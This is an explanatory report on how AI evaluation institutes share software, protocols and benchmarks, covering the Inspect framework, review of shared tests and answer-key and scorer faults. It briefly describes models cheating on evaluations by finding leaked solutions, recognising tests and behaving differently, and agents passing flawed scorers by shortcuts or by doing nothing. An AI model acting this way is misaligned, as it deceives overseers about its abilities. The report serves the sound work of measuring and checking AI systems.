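# Sharing AI evaluation tools and methods between institutions: comparability, quality and the risks of publication

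## What is shared when an AI evaluation is shared, and who shares it

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks for an AI model, together with a procedure for running them and a rule for scoring the answers. Companies use evaluations to find out what a new model can do before they sell it. Governments use them to judge, for example, whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon, and academics use them to study how models behave. A benchmark is an evaluation meant for many parties to use repeatedly to compare models. People do not use the two words consistently. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers written by government institutes, mentions that others often say "benchmark" for a single evaluation and "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing.

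Since 2023, several governments have set up institutes to test AI models. These institutes, along with universities, non-profit testers and the AI companies, publish much of what they use so that others can run the same tests and check the results. What they publish varies widely. For example, an institute may release its software but keep all its test questions secret, and a company may announce a score with almost no explanation of how it got it.

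### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose a university group writes 100 multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Each question is a test item, and the list of correct letters is the answer key. The group needs a prompt, the text that goes around every question and specifies how the model should reply, for example with the letter alone or with its reasoning first. The group must also fix settings such as the model's temperature (how much chance affects its choice of words), its reasoning effort (how much it works through a problem before answering) and the number of attempts at each question. A scorer, which for multiple choice can be a few lines of code, then compares the answers with the key. If the group had asked for written explanations, it would need a rubric (a detailed marking scheme) and probably a second language model to apply it. The evaluation produces a transcript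 of each attempt (the full record of what the model read, wrote and did) and a result, such as 60%.

Together, these choices make up the protocol, and the result means little without it. Consider a model that has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly on any one attempt and gets three attempts at each. If the group averages over all attempts, the expected score is 60%. If it gives credit for a question when at least two attempts are right, the expected score is about 65%. If one right answer is enough, it is about 94%, since the chance of three misses in a row is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. The same transcripts could produce all three scores. Two results are comparable when a difference between them reflects the models and not the way they were tested, so one laboratory's 94% and another's 60% are not comparable when reported without their protocols.

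Tests of agents, meaning models that act on their own through software tools, have more parts. Suppose a government institute wants to know whether a model can break into a badly secured web server. The institute builds an isolated environment, or sandbox, usually a virtual machine with no outside network connection. It installs a server with a known flaw on the machine and hides a short secret string in a file that only an intruder could read. The test item is an instruction ("find the string") plus the whole machine. The answer key is the string and often a written solution.

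A language model only produces text, so the institute also needs a scaffold, the program around a model that lets it work as an agent, with tools, memory and repeated steps. The scaffold passes the model's commands to the machine, returns the output, shortens the history when it grows too long and stops the attempt when it reaches the limit on time or text. A better scaffold or a higher limit can raise the same model's score. The scorer checks only whether the string is correct, so a model that exploited the flaw and a model that found a copy of the solution left on the machine both get full marks. The second case is evaluation cheating, which means scoring by a route the task was not meant to allow, and the institute has to read the transcript to detect it.

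Both tests depend on elicitation, the work of adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that the model shows the ability the testers want to measure. With poor elicitation, a capable model can look harmless. Even with good elicitation, an evaluation may lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the ability or behaviour it claims to measure. For example, a model that finds a planted flaw in a single undefended server might not be able to break into a bank's systems.

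### Releasing software, method, data and results

Each of these parts can be public while the others stay private. Software is the easiest to share. Inspect, from the UK's institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, are evaluation frameworks, meaning software that sends tasks to a model, runs its tools, scores its output and keeps the logs. An institute in Nairobi could install either one and use it to run questions it keeps private. Sharing the software also shares some data, because, as NAAIMES points out, both frameworks come with many public benchmarks already installed.

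Publishing a method means publishing the protocol, or general advice on how to design one. Another institution can then build a similar test, perhaps in a different language, without receiving the original questions. Because the questions differ, the two tests' scores will not be on the same scale, but the two teams can at least see whether they used the same method.

Outsiders who have a test's questions and answers can repeat the test and look for mistakes in the answer key. An institution can also share records of how models answered, publishing some and withholding the rest. Stanford AIMS, a university laboratory, did this in *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which took entries from September to November 2026. It gave entrants a public dataset to train on, and they wrote code to predict whether a given AI system had answered a given question correctly. The laboratory then scored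 that code on recorded responses it has never released.

An institution can also share an evaluation's results while withholding most of the test itself. In October 2026 Scale AI announced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes, which it had developed with the US government's testing centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tested roughly 30 models. They were generally about 50% accurate, the best reached about 67%, and models that recognised a question as potentially dual-use still answered it in most cases. Scale keeps the data private because, according to its head of policy, Max Fenkell, models "overfit" to tests in wide circulation. The precaution is sensible, but it prevents outsiders who doubt the 67% figure from checking the answer key or trying a better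 prompt.

The risk of sharing an evaluation depends on which part is shared and when. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a procedure for how the two government institutes should decide what to share with their foreign counterparts. An institute checks whether the information might be a company's property, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. It should share the information if both answers are clearly no, and hold it back for now if either is clearly yes. Evaluation software and general standards clearly qualify for sharing. Detailed methods, including the tasks and the techniques for drawing out dangerous abilities, need a case-by-case decision. The results of testing an unreleased model stay private, but once the company releases the model, they are also decided case by case.

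### The institutions involved

The British government set up its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test the most advanced models, often before release, and publish research and tools. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through this testing, and note that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted its tools. They also stress that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Eight developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit of 2023 to let the institute check their products before launch, but The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reported in 2024 that it had had trouble getting access.

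The American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, also began as an AI Safety Institute. By June 2025 it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), and it issued its draft guidance on benchmark evaluations under that name. By October 2026 it had a third name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. Its independence is in some doubt, because in November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

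Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The Network dates from November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when the members changed the name and made the UK their coordinator following a meeting in San Diego. DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the British government's announcement, presents the change as a new focus on the science of measurement. The members' motives are not all scientific. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives the aims of American participation as technical practices that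 promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence.

In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance, the document on automated evaluation cited above. It is written for third-party evaluators, who are neither the developer nor the customer, and covers only running existing tests with automatic scoring. Much of it would apply to the cyber task described earlier, but the members left the problems specific to agents to other publications. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says agents will get particular attention in the next round.

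Outside government, academic groups write many of the public benchmarks, and independent evaluators such as the non-profit METR test models and publish protocols. AI companies also do a great deal of testing on their own models. They bring in outside assessors too, who can supply specialist knowledge that a company lacks or extra staff when testing is most intense, according to the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body. By September 2026 key companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, though Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the problem of ensuring that the results are useful.

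### What they gain and what they stand to lose

The most obvious benefit of sharing is that fewer people do the same work twice. Government institutes are small, and a newer one that can start from a working framework and a tested protocol will produce useful work sooner. Thurnherr adds that if institutes in different countries align their methods, developers do not have to meet separate demands in each country and have less to gain by moving to wherever standards are weakest.

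Outside checking is the other large benefit. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute argues in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* that readers need details of an evaluation to interpret its results and judge its quality, and that other researchers can use them to find flaws. UK AISI also hopes to help establish good practice that could later inform formal standards, though it says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not wish to mandate requirements for developers. Because it cannot compel anyone, publishing methods that others choose to adopt is probably one of its stronger ways to influence practice.

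Sharing carries different risks for each party. A company risks its trade secrets. An institute that passes on too much of what a company told it risks losing access to that company's models, since the company can stop submitting them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing has to protect the private information of both sides, evaluators as well as developers, and that existing arrangements serve evaluators especially badly. If the university group runs its science test on a model hosted on the developer's own servers, for example, the developer receives the 100 secret questions.

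Institutes can also share too much. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture", in which institutes stop scrutinising one another's methods because they all use the same ones. If ten institutes use the same test items and the same faulty answer key, their reports will agree but all be wrong.

### Why openness can spoil a test

To let another laboratory reproduce its 60%, the university group has to publish the questions, the answer key, the prompt and the settings. Once the questions are on the web, they may end up in the text companies use to train their next models. This is one form of contamination, which occurs when test items or their answers reach a model through its training data or during the test. Contamination can happen by accident, while gaming is more deliberate. A developer could write thousands of questions in the style of the published hundred, train a model on those, and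 raise its score without a matching gain in scientific ability.

The cyber task has the same problem, because a model can look up the written solution if the institute posts it online and a later tester leaves the sandbox connected to the internet. Prompts that got the model past its refusals would help a real intruder as much as a tester. A model may also show evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises the set-up as a test and behaves differently as a result.

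These dangers come from different parts of an evaluation. For the science test, contamination comes from the items and the answer key, while the scoring code and settings give away almost nothing. For the cyber task, the larger concern is misuse, which comes mostly from the elicitation work. Testers therefore look for ways to share only some parts. They can keep a held-out set, a group of items that they never publish and can use later as an uncontaminated check. In sequestered testing, a custodian runs the submitted models on data that the developers never see. Selective disclosure means publishing an evaluation's purpose, method and limits while withholding whatever would cause harm or spoil the test.

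The International Network has not settled how far to go. In February 2026 its members published a statement drawn from their San Diego discussions, AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed on eight points:

- Evaluators should set clear objectives before they begin.
- They should be transparent about their methods, so that others can replicate the results.
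- They should fit the test conditions to the purpose, whether that is a model's best performance or its ordinary use.
- They should build in quality checks, such as reading transcripts.
- They should report each evaluation separately.
- They should make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
- They should strengthen validity, for instance by giving estimates of uncertainty.
- They should take different languages and cultures into account.

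They also listed five questions they had not agreed on. Should evaluators work from an explicit theory of how a model's abilities could lead to harm? What should they do first when money and time are short? How flexible should report templates be? How should they test whole AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them? The fifth was "What information should be shared, and what should not?"

It is hard to reconcile with the second point of agreement, and the members acknowledged a tension between openness about methods and limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities. They expected the tension to matter less for harmless abilities, such as those that public benchmarks measure. This holds for misuse, because 100 ordinary science questions won't help anyone build a weapon, but not for contamination, which is worst for those same benchmarks. By July the members were advising evaluators to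 consider contamination when they choose a test, and to reduce it by keeping questions or answers private. The Canadian post, which appeared with that guidance, favours openness by default, with exceptions for hazardous data, methods of attack and test sets at risk of contamination. According to ISED, how much of a test set to hold back is still under debate.

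## Building on common evaluation software

Institutions share software more readily than any other part of an evaluation. In May 2024 the British institute released its framework, Inspect, under an open-source licence. The UK government hoped it would lead to "a consistent approach to AI safety evaluations around the world" (*AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, 2024). How much consistency a framework can bring depends on which parts of a test it handles and which it leaves to the people running it.

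### One task, from instruction to log

UK AISI's *Tutorial* for Inspect includes a hacking exercise much like the cyber task described earlier, with a "flag" as the secret string. The tester sets up the exercise in about 20 lines of code, mostly by naming ready-made parts.

The dataset holds one entry per challenge, with the instruction, the flag and any files that belong on the target machine. For each entry, Inspect starts a Docker container (an isolated Linux environment), copies the files in and runs the solver, the part that produces an answer. The solver here is an agent that works in a loop, though for a quiz it can be a single call to the model. On each pass, the model reasons about what to try, calls a tool and reads the output. Its two tools run shell commands and Python code inside the container. The model can submit up to three answers, and Inspect ends the attempt after 30 messages.

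The scorer then searches the submitted answer for the flag and marks it right or wrong. Inspect saves the messages, settings, software versions and score in a log, which the tester can read in a browser or analyse as a table. With an add-on, the tester can also have a second model check every transcript for refusals, signs of evaluation awareness or a badly configured environment.

Testers can swap any of these parts. To test a commercial coding agent such as Claude Code, they replace the solver and keep the dataset, container and log.

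When answers vary too much for a text search, Inspect uses a language model to judge whether they match the answer key. Unless the tester names another model, the model being tested grades its own answers. If two laboratories test different models and keep this default, they run identical code but use different graders, and a gap between the scores may only mean that one model grades more leniently. UK AISI's example command avoids this by naming a separate grader.

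### What the institutes have released

In November 2024 UK AISI worked with London-based Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute to launch Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-to-run benchmarks for the Inspect framework. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, explained that each organisation had been writing its own version of the same benchmarks, which duplicated work and left the code without peer review. He promised that agent benchmarks that had been slow to set up would now run with a single command. UK AISI says the collection has more than 200 evaluations. These are separate tasks within over 120 benchmarks, by the maintainers' count in Inspect Evals' *About the Register*.

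UK AISI has also published sandboxing tools for tests that need more than a Docker container, including UK AISI add-ons for rented Amazon servers and for Proxmox, a system that manages virtual machines. In 2026 it added a guide to the rest of its technical set-up. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* divides the work into five layers:

- Evaluate is the testing framework, which means Inspect.
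- Isolate covers containment, with stronger barriers for riskier tests.
- Connect sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call, and keeps an audit trail and a check on costs.
- Run gives researchers a machine, data and computing power.
- Scale is for hosting the largest open-weight models on supercomputers.

Inspect includes only the first of these, so an institute still has most of the engineering to do after installing it.

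Singapore's Moonshot, which dates from 2024, suits people who prefer not to write code. Users can work in a web interface, choosing "recipes", which each combine a dataset with a scoring method, or "cookbooks", which group several recipes. Moonshot also supports red-teaming, in which a person sends hostile prompts to several models at once to see which ones give unacceptable responses.

### Who has adopted Inspect

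Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had already run tens of thousands of samples on its own framework when it tried Inspect for three months and decided to switch. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives the reasons: rewriting tests for partners' frameworks had been painful, secure sandboxes are better built once than many times, and Inspect's developers answered hard questions within hours. Apollo also worried that moving its old tests might take weeks, that it would lose control over design decisions, and that it might wait longer for new features.

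UK AISI now quotes Apollo as citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves". In the original, Apollo meant features it expected Inspect to gain, so the quotation is weaker evidence of what Inspect could do at the time than it appears.

METR has built a platform called Hawk on top of Inspect. According to METR's *Inspect Hawk*, Inspect supplies the tasks, solvers, scorers and sandboxes, while Hawk starts the cloud machines, manages passwords for the model companies, stores results and controls who may see them. A UK AISI staff member quoted by Arcadia Impact says the US institute based its version of Cybench, a hacking benchmark, on the code in Inspect Evals. More than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect, up from about 50 in late 2024. In a 2025 talk written up in hamel.dev's *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, Allaire said that Anthropic and Google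 DeepMind also use Inspect.

This is good evidence that Inspect saves people work, but much weaker evidence that their tests are better. Apollo expected to build evaluations faster, but it did not report that its results had become more accurate, and the number of contributors measures effort rather than quality. A benchmark with a faulty answer key gives the same wrong scores however popular the framework is.

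### What common code makes uniform

Two institutes that use the same version of Inspect share the code that retries failed model calls, stops agents at their limits, compares answers with the key, isolates the container and writes the log. If their results differ, the cause is less likely to be a quirk in one team's own scoring code.

Most of the protocol is still up to each user. UK AISI's *Task Configuration* explains how to take a published test and replace its solver, scorer or temperature without changing the original code. Users also choose the tools and set the limits on time, messages, text and cost. They can reach the same model through different companies' servers, which can also affect results, for example if an agent doesn't see the error message when a tool fails and so has little chance of fixing its mistake. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that the developers corrected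 Inspect in October 2026 so that models reached through two providers, Groq and Mistral, would receive these messages.

METR measured how much the choice of framework can affect results when it replaced Vivaria, which it had built in 2023, with Inspect. Its main measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR ran five models on the same tasks under both frameworks. The table gives the estimates in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

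| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 (2.8–12.4) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29–94) | 59 (27–114) |
| o3 | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56–247) | 164 (71–437) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104–1,285) | 270 (106–1,258) |

The intervals overlap heavily, partly because they include uncertainty from the choice of tasks. In a more sensitive task-by-task comparison, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria. METR attributes this to Vivaria's scaffold, including its prompts, which happened to suit those two models slightly better. When METR ran three of the models on a revised set of tasks, the two frameworks produced almost the same results (116 and 119 minutes for o3).

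The framework affected some scores slightly. METR attributes most of the change in its published estimates to the new tasks and to chance. GPT-5's horizon, for example, rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR moved to the revised tasks and to Inspect together. An institute that adopts Inspect to make its results comparable removes one modest source of difference, but it still has to agree with its partners on tasks, prompts and budgets.

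### When the shared code is wrong

In the same October, UK AISI fixed two of Inspect's standard scorers, "exact" and "f1", which compare an answer with the key after stripping out details that should not count. Before the fix, the scorers gave full marks if nothing was left of the key after this step. If two questions in a test of 100 had such keys, every model run on the test would have gained up to two points it had not earned. The ranking of the models might well stay the same, but a government checking whether a model has crossed a danger threshold needs an accurate score. The changelog does not include a count of the published results that this bug affected.

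Another October fix stopped Inspect from accepting blank options in multiple-choice questions, since a blank could shift the answer letters. A third fix concerned questions that combine text with images, where Inspect had been moving the text after the images even when the test's author had put it first. UK AISI warned users that scores on tests with these questions might change when they ran them again.

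Default settings can affect evaluations as widely as bugs can. An early release doubled the default limit on a model's output from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), according to a copy of the release notes kept by Safety CLI. The same model, reasoning at length about the same questions, might be cut off under the old limit and finish under the new one.

Shared code spreads improvements just as widely. In October, UK AISI also changed Inspect's Docker containers to block agents, by default, from writing to folders on the tester's own computer. Everyone who updated got the stronger barrier automatically.

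But two laboratories that both report using Inspect may be running different code, because UK AISI released eleven versions between 6 and 31 October 2026 and not everyone updates at once.

Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* sets out how the maintainers number versions of the tests themselves. Each test has a label such as 3-A. The number goes up when a change, such as a new prompt or a corrected scorer, could make new results incomparable with old ones. The letter changes when users have to call the test differently.

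Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses MLE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, to show how a version change can distort comparisons between models. In February 2026 the maintainers raised the time limit per item to six minutes and changed the version label from 3-A to 4-B. In the paper's made-up example, GPT-4o scores 90.9% on the old version and GPT-5 scores 95.5% on the new one. GPT-4o scores 92.0% when rerun on the new version, so part of the apparent progress came from the longer limit. The standard errors are four to six points, so even the remaining 3.5-point gap could be due to chance.

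A tester can either rerun the old models on the new version or keep using the old version for new models. Both cost money, and rerunning may be impossible. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

Two logs with the same task version may not be comparable, although Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* says they are. The task version tracks changes to the test, but the fix to the order of text and images was made in Inspect, which is a separate package. One run of 4-B could therefore use Inspect from before the fix and another from after it. Inspect's logs record the versions of both packages, and anyone comparing two scores should check these as well as the task version.

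### How Inspect Evals reviews contributions

The collection began with close review. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the system its authors ran when the collection held about 70 evaluations. Each group of five to ten volunteer engineers worked for five weeks under one manager. They wrote a plan for each benchmark before coding it, checked one another's work in pairs and read logs to check that the tasks were solvable. Finally, they ran a leading model on the benchmark and compared its score with the published one. They had to investigate any difference of more than 5%. Such differences were fairly common because the original papers left out settings such as temperature.

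That last check is imprecise because contributors often saved money by running only 10–20% of the questions, or as many as $100 would buy. Suppose the published score is 60% and a contributor runs 100 randomly chosen questions. Even with a perfect copy of the benchmark, the result would differ from the published score by more than five points over a quarter of the time, by chance alone. A copy with a bug that lowered the model's score by three points would pass more often than not. The check catches large errors, but the rest have to be found by reading the logs carefully.

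The collection was also short of money and staff. In autumn 2025 Arcadia Impact, which then managed it for UK AISI, asked for funding for three full-time staff and got enough for 1.2. It asked private donors for $50,000 to close the gap and received it. Staff at the UK and US institutes had told Arcadia that they did not fully trust the code and were repeating the quality checks themselves. They had found tests that crashed, and also faults, such as badly configured tools, that changed the results without warning.

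Later events support Arcadia's account of its difficulties, although it had a reason to stress them in a funding appeal. On 8 May 2026 the maintainers stopped accepting code for new tests, having found that keeping up quality in a single package "was not sustainable". Authors now keep each test in their own repository, and Inspect Evals lists it in a register that points to one fixed version of the code.

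The checks on these listings are much lighter. The old rules, set out in Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist*, required a contributor to supply a report on the test's validity and an analysis of transcripts, and a human maintainer then read the code. For the register, automatic checks confirm that the listing is complete and the code exists. An AI reviewer then checks that the test can run, matches its description and contains nothing malicious. Inspect Evals recommends its older standards on validity and scoring but does not require them. The catalogue therefore mixes tests that passed a demanding review with tests that didn't have to, and anyone choosing a test should find out which review it went through.

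Since then the maintainers have also restricted who can change the original collection. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) names that London non-profit as the current maintainer and limits code changes to contributors approved in advance. Anyone else can report faults and upload logs that demonstrate them.

### Monoculture, lock-in and the case for open code

Thurnherr rates evaluation software as safe to share, but her rating doesn't account for research monoculture and lock-in, which she mentions separately. These are probably the most important risks of sharing software.

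She uses "lock-in" to mean that a strategy becomes harder to correct once several institutions have adopted it. Apollo's experience illustrates this with code. Its own framework prioritised type safety, which catches certain programming mistakes before the code runs, and Inspect did not. Apollo switched to Inspect anyway and hoped to persuade its developers to give type safety more priority. METR's platform and Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing how models behave, now also build on Inspect. Each new tool built on Inspect makes it harder to leave and means a design change would disrupt more people.

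Those users also depend on very few developers. In August 2025, ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai* showed that three accounts had opened 1,000 of the 1,613 proposed changes to Inspect's code, and two of the three carry Allaire's name. If he and one colleague had left, a framework that several governments rely on would have lost the people who proposed most of the changes to its code.

The objection to a monoculture is that errors may go unnoticed. Abbas and colleagues warn that a central collection could spread its mistakes across the whole field. When two teams write the same test separately and their scores disagree, they know that something is wrong. Without its own framework to compare with Inspect, METR would not have found that two of its models were sensitive to the scaffold. An international pilot allowed a similar check by running one model on both Inspect and Moonshot. As more testers retire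 their own software, fewer will be able to make such comparisons.

Defenders of common software can reply that its code is open. Anyone can read a scorer, and hundreds of users might find a bug that would have gone unnoticed in one laboratory's private code. This argument has some merit. By August 2025, 192 accounts had reported problems or made requests, and the developers took nine days on average to close a report or request. The licence also lets dissatisfied users copy and change the code.

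But someone has to look for scoring errors. A crash gets reported because it stops people working, while a scorer that awards two points too many produces a believable number, so nobody complains. The staff who repeated Inspect Evals' quality checks were looking for such errors, though Arcadia counted their work as wasted effort. It is wasteful if eight people each check the same test and don't share the results. If they published their findings, the same hours would give the collection the independent review it has struggled to pay for.

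## Checking the quality of a test that others will reuse

A fault in a shared test misleads everyone who runs it, so authors need to check a test before they release it, and users need to know which checks it has passed. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed list of checks for agent tests, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist (ABC). The team, which included UK AISI staff, wrote it after studying 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier reports of faults.

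Most of the checklist is meant to ensure that a test has task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can complete each task if and only if it has the ability in question. The cyber task with the hidden string would lack task validity if someone had left the written solution on the machine. Outcome validity means that the scorer reports a success if and only if the agent has completed the task. The same cyber task would lack outcome validity if the scorer accepted any string of the right length.

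### Definitions, items and answer keys

Checking a test starts with a written definition of what it measures. In *Best Practice*, guidance completed in July 2026, the government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ask for a precise definition, a statement of what it leaves out, and separate measurement of any component skills. For the university group's 100 questions, "scientific ability" would be too loose a definition, but a reviewer can compare "answering graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology without looking anything up" with the questions themselves. If the physics questions also need long arithmetic, the group should measure arithmetic separately, or a model that miscalculates will look as if it doesn't know physics.

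The members also warn that automatic scoring encourages testers to measure abilities that a machine can easily mark rather than the ones they care about.

Next, someone has to read the questions and check the answers. The International Network recommends reading test items by hand "where possible", and ABC has a separate check for the answer key. The work is tedious, but even a few wrong answers per hundred in the key matter a great deal when the models are good.

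Suppose six of the group's 100 answer keys are wrong, and each question has four options. Model A actually answers 98% of questions correctly and Model B 94%, but the scorer marks correct answers to the six faulty questions as wrong. If both models make their mistakes at random, A will score about 92.2% on average and B about 88.5%. The gap shrinks only slightly, from 4 points to 3.7, but B appears to make about one and a half times as many mistakes as A when it really makes three times as many. A model that answered every question correctly would score 94%, so it would never cross a danger threshold that a government had set at 95%.

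Errors in the answer key can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the person who wrote the key relied on an outdated textbook, and B learned from the same one. B makes six mistakes, and three of them match wrong keys. It gets 91 of the 94 sound questions right and undeserved credit for three faulty ones, so it scores 94. A, the stronger model, gets 92 of the sound questions right and no credit for the six faulty ones, so it scores only 92.

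A longer test doesn't solve the problem if the same share of its answer keys is wrong. Going from 100 questions with 6 wrong keys to 1,000 with 60 reduces the standard error on a score of 92% from 2.7 percentage points to 0.9. The result looks more precise, but a model that answers every question correctly would still score only 94%.

A random spot check is not very good at finding these errors. A reviewer who checks 20 of the 100 questions has a one-in-four chance of missing all six. It is quicker to start with the questions that a strong model was marked wrong on. In the second example, A was marked wrong on eight questions, and the key was at fault in six of them. This shortcut won't find errors that the model shares with the key, so someone who knows the subject still has to read the rest.

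Faults on this scale occur in real benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks. In each, an agent tries to fix a reported bug, and the scorer runs tests on the resulting program. Other researchers found that agents had passed 5.2% of these tasks without a correct fix. Zhu and colleagues report that such errors made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard places wrong.

Grading errors distort some measurements more than they distort accuracy. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, describes such errors in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The researchers were measuring whether agents could predict their own failures. An agent that solved a task and said it was confident looked overconfident if the answer key was wrong. When the researchers removed the tasks with known grading errors, almost every agent's predictability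 score improved.

### Solvable tasks, scorers and judges

A task may be impossible even if its answer key is perfect. ABC recommends writing an automatic solver, a script that runs the known solution from start to finish and confirms that the scorer accepts it. It also recommends checking trial runs for odd patterns. A task that ought to be easy may be broken if agents keep failing it, and a hard task probably has a shortcut if a weak agent keeps passing it.

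A task that worked when a test was released can break later. OSWorld tests whether agents can use a desktop computer, and some of its tasks involve live websites. By the time Zhu and colleagues examined it, changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section. As a result, a leading open-source agent scored 28 percentage points too low on that section. Test developers can avoid this by including a frozen copy of each website in the test.

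The author needs to test the scorer on answers whose correct marks are already known, including wrong answers and an empty one. In τ-bench's airline section, for example, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change. A good agent should look up the rules and refuse. The scorer only checked that the booking was unchanged at the end, so an agent that did nothing passed all of these tasks. It scored 38% on the section, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. A single run with empty answers would have exposed the problem before release and taken very little effort.

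Scorers can also be too strict. Zhu and colleagues cite work on mathematics tests in which unstated assumptions about answer format lowered scores by 5.3%. The trial should therefore include correct answers in unusual wording. If the scorer needs a particular format, the instructions to the model must specify it.

Language-model judges are harder to check because they have no fixed rule to inspect. The International Network asks evaluators to compare a judge's marks with human marks on a representative sample of answers, and suggests using several judges and measuring how often they agree. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, used a judge without measuring its accuracy. The judge accepted empty replies on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A". Together, this flaw and a weakness in text matching inflated results by 1.4% to 5.2%.

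A judge's high rate of agreement with humans can be misleading. If people accept 90 answers out of 100, a judge that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time but is useless. The test's author should report separately how often the judge passes answers that people rejected. In a test of dangerous abilities, rejecting good answers is the worse mistake, because it makes a capable model look safe.

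### Limits and version numbers

Under ABC, benchmark authors should describe any faults that are too expensive to remove and give evidence of how much they affect scores. For example, a group without the budget to check 5,000 answer keys could check 200 chosen at random and publish the error rate with its margin of error. But eight of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design or code.

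When someone fixes a fault in a test, the test needs a new version number. The International Network suggests a three-part number, such as 1.0.0. The first part marks significant design changes, the second marks additions and adjustments, and the third marks bug fixes.

This scheme is standard in software but fits evaluations poorly, because a bug fix can change scores more than a redesign does. For example, *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes repairs to CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can attack web applications. The three had helped to write both the test and ABC, and they made the repairs after applying the checklist to their own work. In trial runs, a fairly weak agent kept passing a task meant to require a complicated attack, because it was reaching the target by a route that skipped the attack. On nine other tasks, the scorer accepted a trace of an attempted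 attack as proof that the attack had worked. After they tightened that rule, agents' success rates fell by up to 32.5 percentage points.

The repaired benchmark was released as version 2.0, so users can see that they shouldn't mix its scores with earlier ones. Read literally, the Network's scheme would have allowed 1.0.1. Inspect Evals raises the main version number whenever results stop being comparable, which is safer for people who only read the scores.

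CVE-Bench had already won a prize for safety benchmarks, and its paper was highlighted at a leading machine-learning conference. The judges and reviewers either missed the faults or noticed them without stopping the release, so a peer-reviewed paper is weak evidence that a test's scorer works.

### Official guidance and its force

Official guidance only partly covers these checks, and most of it is voluntary. The main American document, NIST AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks and was released as a draft on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described the practices as preliminary and invited comments until 31 March. The International Network was still citing the draft in July, and no final version appears to have been published by early December.

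The NIST draft covers choosing and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Smith's (2026) summary in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, evaluators should write down what each benchmark measures, and whether that is the ability of interest or only a stand-in for it. The draft also says that automated benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time. Much of the rest concerns how to run a test, including prompts, settings and internet access. The Princeton researchers wanted the draft's advice on debugging to include a warning that faulty benchmarks can distort measures of reliability more than measures of accuracy.

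The International Network based its own guidance on this draft, and that guidance is also voluntary. It covers only existing tests, so it gives little help to anyone planning to write one. It recommends ABC, among other publications, for agent tests. The most detailed quality rules for writing a shared agent benchmark therefore come from an academic paper whose only official standing is that recommendation.

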